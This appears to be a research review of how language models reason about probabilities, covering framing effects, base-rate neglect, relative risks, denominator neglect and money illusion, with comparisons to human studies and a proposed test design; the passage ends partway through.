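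Judging whether someone should rob a store is also a different task from interpreting a probability, and small changes in the wording of a negation can change models' answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on what follows from words such as "probably" and "might". Asking "Is it incorrect that...?" instead of "Is it not correct that...?" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points, though the questions meant the same thing. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. A statement about a 40% chance doesn't, so we can't use the 64-point figure to estimate how much "not" contributes in the advice benchmark.

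*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in nine downloadable models that answered legal, financial and medical questions in plain and negated forms. No model correctly answered every yes-or-no version of the questions about any case, though this is a demanding standard because each case had at least 54 versions. Some questions were also awkward. For example, a plain "yes" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could confuse a human reader.

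Models can give inconsistent probabilities even when the questions contain no negation. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked three small models for the probabilities of two outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". They asked about each outcome in a separate prompt and converted the other probabilities in the prompt to match. The two answers should have added up to one, but in all three models they often didn't. The discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase.

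Adding a third version to the advice benchmark, one that gives a 40% chance of failure, would most cleanly isolate the effect of "not". If advice under "will fail" matched advice under "will not succeed", the negation would hardly matter. If it matched advice under the gain version instead, the negation would explain almost all of the framing effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so we don't know how much of their 32.4% comes from negation. However, older experiments with words such as "mortality" show that models can respond to framing without a "not".

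### Lung surgery, by survival and by mortality

In the best-known medical example, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying.

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave a similar case to GPT-4. They had the model play 500 clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location, and gave each one both versions of the case. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of responses when the prompt gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave mortality figures. This gap of 63 percentage points was much larger than the 34-point gap in earlier research on physicians, according to a news report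 by Petrova (2025), *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*.

The 500 simulated clinicians were all the same model, and their characteristics made little difference to its answers, so they are closer to 500 repetitions of one test than to a survey of 500 doctors. The large number makes the estimate precise for this case, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would respond as strongly to another operation or another description of lung cancer. The case is also well known, so the human results may have been in GPT-4's training data.

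Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the same case, though it showed other biases, some in the opposite direction from people's. So even in 2024, a large effect in one model was weak evidence about other models, and both of these models are now old.

A newer medical test found a much smaller effect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) asked models about treatments covered by systematic reviews, which pool the available studies on a question, and measured how often the answers agreed about which way the evidence pointed. When the framing varied, agreement fell from a baseline of about 76.1% to 71.5% for technical questions and from 75.5% to 71.9% for plain-language questions, so most of the disagreement was already present at baseline.

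One possible reason for the smaller effect is that these questions are about medical research findings that may have been in a model's training data. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the percentage in the prompt is almost the only relevant information available to the model. The medical effect was larger in conversations with several turns, so single-question tests may underestimate the effect in long chats.

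### Rating a single percentage

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested attribute framing on 20 models, with 1,000 test cases for each. The model played a manager who had to evaluate something from one percentage, stated either favorably or as the remaining percentage on the opposite measure. For example, if one version said that 85% of deliveries arrive on time, the other would say that 15% arrive late. The model could reason in writing before it chose a rating from 1 to 7.

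Malberg and colleagues turned each pair of ratings into a score:

framing score = (rating under positive wording − rating under negative wording) / the larger of the two ratings

A score of 0 means the model gave the same rating under both wordings, and a positive score means it gave a better rating under the positive wording. The average across models was 0.41, compared with 0.01 for a program that picked answers at random. Most models scored between 0.35 and 0.53. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest published score of any model, 0.10, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of all its tests, so its low score isn't good evidence of consistency.

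A model would score 0.40 if it gave a 5 under positive wording and a 3 under negative wording. The same two-point drop produces a higher score at the bottom of the scale. A drop from 7 to 5 scores 0.29, while a drop from 3 to 1 scores 0.67, so an average of 0.41 doesn't correspond to any particular number of rating points. It also can't be compared with the 32.4% in the advice benchmark, which measures how often an answer changed, not how far it moved.

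Opposite measures aren't always exact complements. If 15% of customers are dissatisfied, some of the other 85% may be indifferent, so a model would have good reason to rate that result lower than 85% satisfaction. GPT-4o filled in the details of these test cases. The researchers checked 300 cases covering all 30 biases in their study and found possible flaws in three, but they don't report a separate check of whether the framing pairs were exact complements.

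### What "uncertain" means to the person asking

Counting only switches between "yes" and "no" would have made the models in the advice benchmark look almost perfectly stable. But a change from "uncertain" to "no" can matter just as much to the person asking. Someone keen to invest in a friend's startup may go ahead after hearing "uncertain" but stop after hearing "no". Someone reluctant would be persuaded only by a "yes", so the change that matters to them is from "yes" to "uncertain".

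The startup prompt omits how much of the $8,000 the person could lose and how large a return they might earn. "Uncertain" is a reasonable answer under either wording, and it gives the person a reason to find out more. When loss wording changes that answer to "no", the model gives firmer advice without any new information. A change from "yes" to "uncertain" may instead correct an answer that was too confident.

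Zhang and colleagues measured only consistency, so their results can't show which wording produces better advice. Comparing answers with those from their neutral version wouldn't show this either, because the neutral version, like the gain version, states the probability of a positive outcome.

The difference could matter more when software acts on the answer. Suppose a company uses a model to screen proposals, sends the "uncertain" ones to a person and rejects those that get a "no". If the model answered as it did on the benchmark scenarios, about 20% of the proposals would reach a human reviewer when the applicant stated the chance of success, but not when the applicant stated the chance of failure.

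## Do models ignore base rates?

Language models seldom ignore a base rate when the prompt gives every number needed for the calculation. They do worse when they have to estimate the base rate themselves, or when the prompt pairs a stated base rate with a stereotyped description of a person. In a 2024 test with such a description, six leading models gave nearly the same answer whether 75 or 25 of the 100 people in a sample were computer scientists.

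Bayes' rule is easier to apply to these experiments in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the mammogram problem, this ratio is about 8.3, so a positive result turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into 8.3 to 99. A simple test for neglect is to change the base rate, keep the evidence the same, and check whether the odds in the model's answer change by the same factor as the prior odds.

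### When the prompt gives every number

Chatbots gave mixed answers to the mammogram problem in 2023. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave the problem as counts, with a correct answer of 8 in 103. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 got it right in March and wrong in August, while Google's Bard did the reverse. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, got it right. Talboy and Fuller recorded one answer per model on each date, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the changes.

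Talboy and Fuller also tried a version without numbers, which said only that "very few" women have breast cancer and that some women with and without it test positive. Both GPT models answered 10% and Bard answered 80%. Talboy and Fuller counted all three as biased because none matched the 7.7% they expected. But nothing in that prompt implies 7.7%, and 10% is a sensible guess for a rare disease, so only Bard's answer looks like base-rate neglect.

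GPT-4 did much better in the 2024 study that found its 63-point framing gap. Wang and Redelmeier gave it two versions of a case about a positive viral screening test. According to Petrova, prevalence was high in one version and low in the other. GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of responses to one version and 93% of responses to the other. Base-rate neglect was the only one of the study's ten biases that it didn't clearly show.

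In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) found something similar when they gave 15 models problems that contained all the necessary figures. The best models did better than people, while weaker ones often miscalculated or misunderstood the question.

Screening-test problems with a stated prevalence and false-positive rate are standard textbook exercises, so a model may answer one correctly because it recognizes it. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 24 new scenarios for models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and gave each scenario base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. In one set, the test detects 90% of cases and has a 10% false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the correct probabilities after a positive result are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%.

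Jhang measures the slope of a model's log odds against the log odds of the base rate. The slope is 1 for a model that follows Bayes' rule and 0 for one that ignores the base rate. A model that just repeats the base rate also has a slope of 1, so Jhang checks the size of the errors too.

In Jhang's preliminary screening, performance on these problems was already near the ceiling. In a later part of the study, asking for a short step-by-step calculation brought the error close to its minimum, while asking for a weight on each of several candidate answers raised it by 2.75 percentage points. New stories rule out a memorized answer, but the right formula is still easy to recognize when a base rate appears next to a detection rate and a false-positive rate.

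A less recognizable problem gave models more trouble. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) adapted a children's puzzle about a girl who has lost a card. The card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't, and it now says the card isn't next to it. Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of those. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat says it isn't, or two-thirds.

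OpenAI's o3-mini concluded that the cat was probably telling the truth, as you would expect from someone who ignored the 90%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same mistake in one of two runs. In the other, it gave the right answer for a bad reason, relying mainly on the 90% and giving little weight to what the cat said. DeepSeek R1 used Bayes' rule and got it right. These results show that models that reason in writing can still neglect a base rate, but one or two runs per model are too few to show how often they do.

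None of the three models turned the percentages into counts on its own, although counts make such problems much easier for people. When Araya told them to use counts, all three picked the right location, but only o3-mini calculated the probability correctly. DeepSeek, which had solved the puzzle without counts, now gave 50% instead of two-thirds. Araya considers the models' preference for percentages a bias. That preference would matter to a student who needs a clear explanation, but these few runs don't show that it makes the models' own answers worse.

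### When the model has to supply the base rate

A person who asks about a symptom usually doesn't know how common the disease is. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on five cases that 553 clinicians had answered in an earlier survey. GPT-4 estimated the probability of disease before and after a test, 100 times for each case. The table compares the median answers with reference ranges from medical research.

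| Case | Before test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Hypothetical test | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

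GPT-4 correctly answered the hypothetical test case, a basic statistics question that most clinicians got badly wrong. In the other four cases, GPT-4 had to estimate the figures itself, and its answers after a positive test were far too high in three.

In the pneumonia case, GPT-4 started too high and then raised its estimate too much. The middle of the reference range is about 34% before the test and 56% after a positive result, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Applying that ratio to GPT-4's starting estimate of 72% gives 86%. GPT-4 answered 95%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 7. If it had started from 34% and made the same oversized update, it would have reached about 79%, so both errors contributed to its overestimate.

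GPT-4's answers about cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, look more like base-rate neglect. It put the risk at 3%, within the reference range, and then at 69% after a positive test. But it may have taken its 3% estimate into account and greatly overestimated the test's accuracy. We can't tell which error it made because it had to supply both the initial risk and the test's accuracy itself.

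GPT-4's good result on breast cancer may come partly from memorization. Its answers of 1% before the mammogram and 8% after a positive one almost exactly match the textbook problem, while the reference probability for this patient before testing was only 0.2–0.3%. The urinary case was presented as an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians identified this and GPT-4 did not, so its error was mainly a wrong diagnosis.

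GPT-4's estimates before testing still had a smaller average error than the clinicians' estimates, partly because they varied less. Two openly available models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, did much worse with real patient records. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave them the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. On average, the models' estimates were hardly better than chance at separating patients who had a condition from those who didn't.

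The percentages were also too high for the rarest condition, heart failure, which affected 11% of the patients. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was 59 percentage points for Mistral and 77 for Llama, compared with about 10 for a statistical model trained on the same records. Gaps as large as Mistral's and Llama's must come mostly from overestimates, because a model that answered 0% for everyone would be off by only 11 points. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt cut Llama's gap to 1 point, so these figures depend heavily on the prompt.

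A model can also mention base rates and get them wrong. In August 2023, Talboy and Fuller described a shy, tidy man named Steve to three chatbots and asked them to rank five occupations by how likely he was to have each. All three put librarian first. Talboy and Fuller treated equal probabilities as the right answer, even though the occupations aren't equally common and Tversky and Kahneman designed the problem to test whether people account for that. Bard justified its ranking partly by claiming that there are many more jobs for librarians and middle school teachers than for farmers, salesmen or pilots, but salespeople far outnumber librarians.

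Li and Rui studied this kind of error in a problem about a graduate student named Adam. They wrote a description that fitted agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest of three fields, and asked five models how likely Adam was to be in each. The models' probabilities closely followed how much he resembled a typical student in each field, and tended to be higher for smaller fields. A description can justify favoring a small field, but the models' own estimates implied that this one gave almost no information about Adam's field.

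Prompts that stressed Bayes' rule didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mentioned the rule but kept judging by resemblance, and calculated step by step only after the fourth and most explicit rewrite of the prompt. Even then, it used base rates between 10% and 30% for the smallest field, though it had put that field's share of students at 2% to 4% when asked separately. Applying Bayes' rule can't correct for a base rate that is several times too high.

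### When the experimenter changes the base rate

Models do respond to information about how common diseases are likely to be. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 published radiology quiz cases, asking for three possible diagnoses for each. Without any context, the list contained the right answer in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt described them as quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when it described the patient as visiting a primary care clinic.

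In one case, the right answer was a rare pelvic infection called actinomycosis. Claude's first diagnosis was the more common pelvic inflammatory disease, but Claude changed it to actinomycosis when the prompt mentioned the quiz. Common diseases are more likely in a clinic, and Claude couldn't know that the setting was false, so its lower score under the clinic prompt doesn't show bad reasoning.

This is weaker evidence that Claude uses base rates *correctly*. The prompts gave no figures, so we don't know how large the shift should have been. The quiz prompt could also have helped Claude recall published cases from its training data, and the clinic prompt told it to act as a primary care physician.

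Li and Rui ran a more exact test. They told six models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors, some in computer science and the rest in the humanities, and that one description, of a man named Jason, had been drawn at random. Each model had to give the probability that Jason was a computer scientist. In one version, 75 of the professors were computer scientists, and in the other, 25 were. The odds before reading the description are 3 to 1 in the first version and 1 to 3 in the second, so the odds after reading it should be nine times as high in the first version, whatever the description contains.

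The table gives the average answers for a description that fits neither group and for one that fits a stereotypical computer scientist. The human figures come from earlier experiments with groups of 70 and 30, where the odds should differ by a factor of about 5.4.

| Model | Neutral description: 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | Stereotyped description: 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | Ratio of odds, stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
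| GPT-4o | 75% | 25% | 78% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 25% | 82% | 79% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 25% | 76% | 65% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 27% | 89% | 76% | 2.6 |
| Mistral Large | 75% | 50% | 84% | 77% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 25% | 88% | 83% | 1.5 |
| People | 63% | 43% | 81% | 67% | 2.0 |

With the neutral description, four of the six models had a ratio of about 9, so they could use the base rate. With the stereotyped description, all six nearly ignored it. GPT-4o answered 74% when 25 of the professors were computer scientists and only 78% when 75 were. Multiplying the odds by 9 would have raised its answer to about 96%. A description of a typical humanities professor produced the same pattern.

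This is neglect in the strict sense, because the base rate was in the prompt and the expected ratio doesn't depend on how informative the description is. The models were able to do the calculation. When the prompt said "compute your probability" instead of "indicate your probability", they applied Bayes' rule step by step and the neglect disappeared. The problem is adapted from a well-known experiment about lawyers and engineers, so familiarity may have affected the results here too.

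An earlier risk estimate for an individual patient can have a much larger effect. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate intensive-care patients' risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the current measurements fixed and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the models' own estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

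The models clearly didn't ignore that earlier estimate, even when it was misleading. Their average error was 59 points when the estimate pointed away from what later happened to the patient, and 33 when it pointed toward the actual outcome. But the estimate isn't a base rate, and it is unclear how much weight it deserved once newer measurements were available. The result may differ from the Jason test because the estimate already looked like an answer to the question, while the number of computer scientists still had to be combined with a description.

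### When the base rate is about men and women

Using a base rate about a social group can be accurate and still seem unfair. In *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others*, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that people used such base rates in their own estimates but condemned someone else for doing so. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated these experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

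In the first experiment, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model answered three sets of questions in one conversation:

- How likely is it that the man is the doctor, and how likely that the woman is?
- The man (or, in other runs, the woman) recently performed surgery. How likely is each possibility now?
- What percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery?

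The first and third sets supply all the inputs for Bayes' rule, so Vitali and Banaji could compare each model's second answer with the one implied by its own figures. In some runs, they asked the third set first. They collected 420 conversations per model and compared them with the answers of 294 people from Cao and colleagues' study.

Before hearing about the surgery, GPT-4o typically gave a 73% chance that the man was the doctor, and Claude 67%. In at least 99% of runs, the models also said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If the man performed surgery, Bayes' rule then gives

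P(man is the doctor) = 0.73 × d / (0.73 × d + 0.27 × 0) = 100%

where d is the share of male doctors who perform surgery. The 0.73 cancels out, and any other starting estimate above zero would give the same result. If the woman performed surgery, she is the doctor with equal certainty.

People estimated that some nurses perform surgery, which makes the base rate matter. Suppose that 60% of doctors and 10% of nurses perform surgery. With the same 73%, a man who performed surgery has a 94% chance of being the doctor, and a woman who did has a 69% chance. An experiment can detect base-rate neglect in that situation, but not if no nurses perform surgery. The models' mostly high answers in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of whether they use base rates.

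The order of the questions also mattered. All 210 of Claude's answers about who was the doctor were 100% when it gave its figures for doctors and nurses first, compared with a median of 95% when it gave them last. Vitali and Banaji consider answers below 100% too low, given the models' own figures. But "0%" may be rounded from "almost none", in which case 95% could be the more sensible answer.

In another experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated a statement by someone who had heard that a man and a woman both performed surgery, and who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. People's median ratings of the statement's intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness were 3 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude.

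Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models themselves had just used base rates about men and women. The charge is weaker than it looks, because if nurses never perform surgery, both people are certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong to say that the man is more likely to be one. A low accuracy rating is therefore correct given the figures the models gave in the first experiment, but this doesn't explain why Claude also gave the statement the lowest possible fairness score every time.

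The objection is weaker for other jobs. Both models also condemned Person X for saying that a man who carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who did. Plenty of people who aren't butchers carve meat, so the base rate should matter. People's ratings varied with the job, and they didn't reliably condemn the same kind of judgment about construction workers pouring concrete. These results suggest that the models penalize some correct uses of a base rate by other people, which is a different failing from neglecting base rates in their own estimates.

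### How GPT-5's errors differ from people's

Newer models can be much more consistent than people in their probability judgments. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) repeated a study from shortly before the 2020 election, in which Americans judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win certain states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one of the original participants.

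People rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in 58.5% of such judgments, while GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. In 37% of the human errors, people rated the combination above *both* of its parts, for example by judging Biden more likely to win Ohio and Michigan than to win either state. Only 0.5% of GPT-5's errors were of this kind.

The probabilities people gave the two candidates in the same state added up to a total that differed from 100% by 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's almost always added up to 100%. But GPT-5 answered the six questions about single states first and had access to its last seven answers, so it could have subtracted its estimate for one candidate from 100% to get its estimate for the other.

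GPT-5's remaining errors about "and" and "or" had a correlation of 0.97 across runs, while among people the two kinds of error were almost unrelated. Imannezhad and colleagues take the model's high correlation as a sign that one mechanism produces both.

Checking that probabilities add up catches many human errors but can't detect a bad base rate. A model that gives a 72% chance of pneumonia and a 28% chance of no pneumonia would pass this check, though 72% is far too high for the patient Rodman and colleagues describe.

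### Which prompts still produce neglect?

The best evidence of neglect comes from prompts that state a base rate and add a stereotyped description without saying how informative it is. That evidence is from 2024 models, and rewording the request removed the effect, so the Jason test needs repeating on current models. Jhang's newer experiment can't replace that test because its prompts supply every figure. When prompts do so, neglect now seems rare, apart from occasional failures on disguised problems such as the cat puzzle.

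When a prompt leaves the model to find the base rate, its answer can be just as bad, but often because it started from the wrong figure. To distinguish this from neglect, an experimenter could ask the model for the base rate and the test's accuracy, then calculate the answer those figures imply. If the model's wrong answer matches the calculated one, the model needs better figures; otherwise, it failed to use the figures it had.

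## Are models misled by relative risks and missing denominators?

Some models ignore a denominator even when the prompt states it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, offered six models a choice between a 1-in-10 and an 8-in-100 chance of winning $2. Two models picked the worse chance in at least 87% of their answers, one did so in 43%, and the other three almost never did. It is still unknown whether relative risks mislead models, because no published experiment appears to have taken one medical trial and changed only whether the prompt gives its result as a relative reduction, an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat.

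### How people read "cuts deaths by half"

Clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it cuts the relative risk of death by 50% than when told that it cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, or that 100 patients must take it to prevent one death. All three describe the same effect, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, which cites this finding. Patients are also more willing to start a lipid-lowering drug when they see the relative risk reduction.

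Part of this preference could be a guess about the unstated starting risk. *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* gives more direct evidence of confusion. Clinicians in the study reported what they would tell a particular patient about the chance that a treatment would prevent a particular disease. The right answer is the absolute reduction, but few clinicians gave a figure in that range. Most answered in the range of the relative reduction, and between a third and a half went above it. Those who overestimated the benefit were more likely to report recommending the treatment to similar patients.

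*NNTs and NNHs* (Root and Smeeth, 2017) gives an example of how large this mistake can be. Statins lower the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 20%, whatever the starting risk. For someone with a 1% risk over ten years, the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points, so 500 people must take the drug for one to benefit. For someone with a 20% risk, it falls by 4 points, and the number needed to treat is 25. A doctor who told both patients that they had a 20% chance of benefiting would overstate the benefit by a factor of 5 for the high-risk patient and 100 for the low-risk one.

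### One black marble in ten, or eight in a hundred?

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 American adults three questions about ratios and relative amounts. One question offered $2 for drawing a black marble from either a small tray with 1 black marble in 10 or a large tray with 8 in 100. The large tray is the worse bet, but 36% of people chose it. When they repeated the question in a later survey, 38% chose it.

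Another question tested whether people think about savings in relative terms. Some people imagined buying a $30 calculator and others a $250 jacket, and both groups could save $10 by driving ten minutes to another store. The saving is a third of the calculator's price but 4% of the jacket's. In the calculator group, 74% said they would drive, compared with 34% in the jacket group.

The third question asked people how much they supported a rule requiring fire extinguishers in cars. Some read that the rule would save "the 150 people" who die each year in a certain type of fire, and others that it would save "98% of the 150 people". Average support on a five-point scale was 4.03 for the first version and 4.29 for the second, even though the second saves three fewer people. A plausible explanation is that 98% is clearly close to the maximum, while 150 is hard to judge without a comparison.

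Toubia and colleagues collected these answers to test "digital twins". For each participant, a model reads that person's answers to hundreds of survey questions and predicts their answers to the rest. Twins built with GPT-4.1-mini showed all three effects. Zhang and Ma then gave the same material to six other models, asking for answers without written reasoning. The last column of the table shows how much average support rose when "98% of" was added.

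| | Chose the worse tray | Would drive to save $10 on a calculator | Would drive to save $10 on a jacket | Extra support for saving "98% of" the 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 74% | 34% | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 0% | 93% | 18% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 93% | 26% | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 43% | 79% | 55% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 87% | 100% | 99% | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 67% | 5% | 0.47 |
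| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 67% | 49% | 0.08 |

In their text, Zhang and Ma name only DeepSeek V4-Flash as showing denominator neglect. They checked which models reproduced the human pattern, in which a minority picks the large tray. Qwen and Gemma apparently failed that check because a large majority of their twins picked the large tray, which is a stronger form of the error.

These models were supposed to predict other people's answers, but in the tray task they seem to have given their own answers and largely disregarded the person. Four of the six models gave the same answer for about 99% of the participants, although the participants themselves disagreed. It is therefore unlikely that most of the models' wrong choices in this task were correct predictions of people's mistakes.

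A stronger objection is that the large tray was always the worse bet, as the large bowl was in the jelly-bean experiments that Dale and colleagues criticized. The large tray was also the second option in the survey, so a model that favored the second option would produce Gemma's 99%, and one that favored the first would look perfectly rational. Swapping the order of the options and adding a version in which the large tray holds 12 black marbles would settle the question.

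The models' results also varied by question. DeepSeek V3-0324 never chose the worse tray, yet its answers about the $10 saving differed by 75 percentage points between the calculator and the jacket, compared with 40 points for people. Qwen usually chose the worse tray but would almost always drive for the $10. So a model can compare two ratios correctly and still judge a fixed amount by its share of something larger, which is the habit that makes relative risk reductions misleading. However, the savings question is famous, and a model asked to imitate a person might exaggerate an effect it has read about.

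An early GPT model showed a similar preference for relative value in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023). People tend to rate an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. Their average ratings of the two gifts differed by 0.89 points, and the model's by 1.98. In standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing such effects, the model's effect was about 12 times as large as people's (9.25 against 0.78), mostly because the model gave nearly the same rating every time, which made its standard deviation tiny. Effect sizes of this kind therefore can't be compared between people and models.

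### A test for relative risks

Root and Smeeth's statin figures would make a good basis for the missing experiment. A tester could invent a drug, keep its price and side effects the same in every version, and describe its benefit over ten years in seven ways:

| Starting risk in the prompt | Benefit in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1% | Cuts the risk by 20% |
| 1% | Cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points |
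| 1% | 500 people must take it for one to benefit |
| 20% | Cuts the risk by 20% |
| 20% | Cuts the risk by 4 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 people must take it for one to benefit |
| Not stated | Cuts the risk by 20% |

The model would rate the drug's benefit from 1 to 7 and say whether it recommends the drug. In separate conversations, it would estimate how many of 1,000 patients the drug would spare. Asking both questions in one conversation could change the rating, because the model would already have worked out the absolute benefit.

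A wrong estimate for the 1,000 patients would show that the model can't do the conversion. If the estimate is right but the model rates the drug higher when told "20%" than when told "0.2 percentage points", it can do the conversion but still rates the drug by the more impressive number. The number needed to treat is a further check because it is smaller when the drug works better. A model that took large numbers as a sign of large benefits would prefer a drug with a number needed to treat of 500 to one with 25.

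Using two starting risks lets us measure the problem without deciding what rating the drug deserves. The benefit is 20 times as large for patients at 20% risk as for those at the lower risk, so the model should rate the drug clearly higher for them in every format. If the ratings differ when the prompt gives percentage points but are equal when it gives the relative reduction, the model is ignoring the starting risk when given the relative reduction.

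The version without a starting risk instead tests whether the model detects that a figure it needs is missing. In a good answer, the model would request the patient's risk or explain how the benefit depends on it. The tester should also count such requests in the complete versions, because a model that always requests more details would otherwise appear to have detected the gap.

The test also needs repeated runs of the same version as a baseline, and more than one drug. If recommendations split about evenly, the margin of error on the gap between two formats would be about 25 percentage points with 30 runs of each version. With 400 runs of each, spread over 40 invented drugs, it would be about 7 points if the runs were independent. Using invented drugs keeps a model from recalling what doctors say about real ones such as statins.

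### Pay rises and the price level

Inflation poses a similar problem, because the real value of a sum of money is the sum divided by the price level. Economists call it money illusion when people compare only the sums. Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, gave twelve classic money illusion scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each scenario ten times through its free chatbot, and the published percentages combine all 60 answers per scenario.

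In one scenario, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise in a year with 4% inflation. Barbara's real raise is 1.05 / 1.04 − 1, or about 1%, so Ann is better off. When asked who was better off in economic terms, the models chose Ann in 98% of answers, compared with 71% of people in the original study.

The models outperformed people by even more on a question about three house sales. Adam sold for 23% less than he paid after prices in general had fallen by 25%, so he made a small real gain. Carl sold for 23% more than he paid after prices in general had risen by 25%, so he made a small real loss. The models ranked Adam's sale first in 98% of answers, while 37% of people ranked Adam's first and 48% ranked Carl's first.

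When the question was who was *happier*, the models chose Ann in only 47% of answers. Ciganovic and colleagues interpret this as some money illusion. But the question is about the two women's feelings, and if people do pay too much attention to the size of a raise, Barbara may well be happier. Choosing Barbara could therefore be a prediction of people's money illusion rather than a sign of the model's own. The same applies to a question about which of two companies would have more trouble with morale.

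A choice between contracts gives better evidence of a wording effect. A company can agree to sell computers in two years either at a fixed $1,200 or at the market price at that time. The models chose the market price in all 60 answers when the contracts were explained in real terms, but in 60% of answers when they were explained in dollars. Among people, 81% and 59% respectively chose the market price. The change in wording therefore shifted the models' choices by 40 percentage points and people's by 22, although the models had been much better than people at adjusting for inflation in the questions about raises and houses.

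Part of this difference may arise because the versions give different information. The real-terms version states that production costs rise with inflation, so that selling at the market price protects the profit. The dollar version leaves the reader to work that out. A third version with neither explanation fell in between, with 72% of answers favoring the market price.

In one scenario, most of the models' answers also matched the typical human mistake. Tom's bookstore paid $20 a copy for a set of books, and Joe's paid $22 for the same books a year later, after 10% inflation. Tom sold his copies for $44 each and Joe sold his for $45. If both sold at the same time, Joe did better, because Tom's $20 is worth $22 in current money, so Tom made $22 a copy and Joe made $23. The models chose Tom in 77% of answers. But Tom would be the right choice if he had sold a year before Joe, so the models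 may have misread when he sold.

Some of the answers named money illusion or cited the original study, so recognition of the problems may partly explain the good results on raises and houses.

### A correct sum and the wrong word

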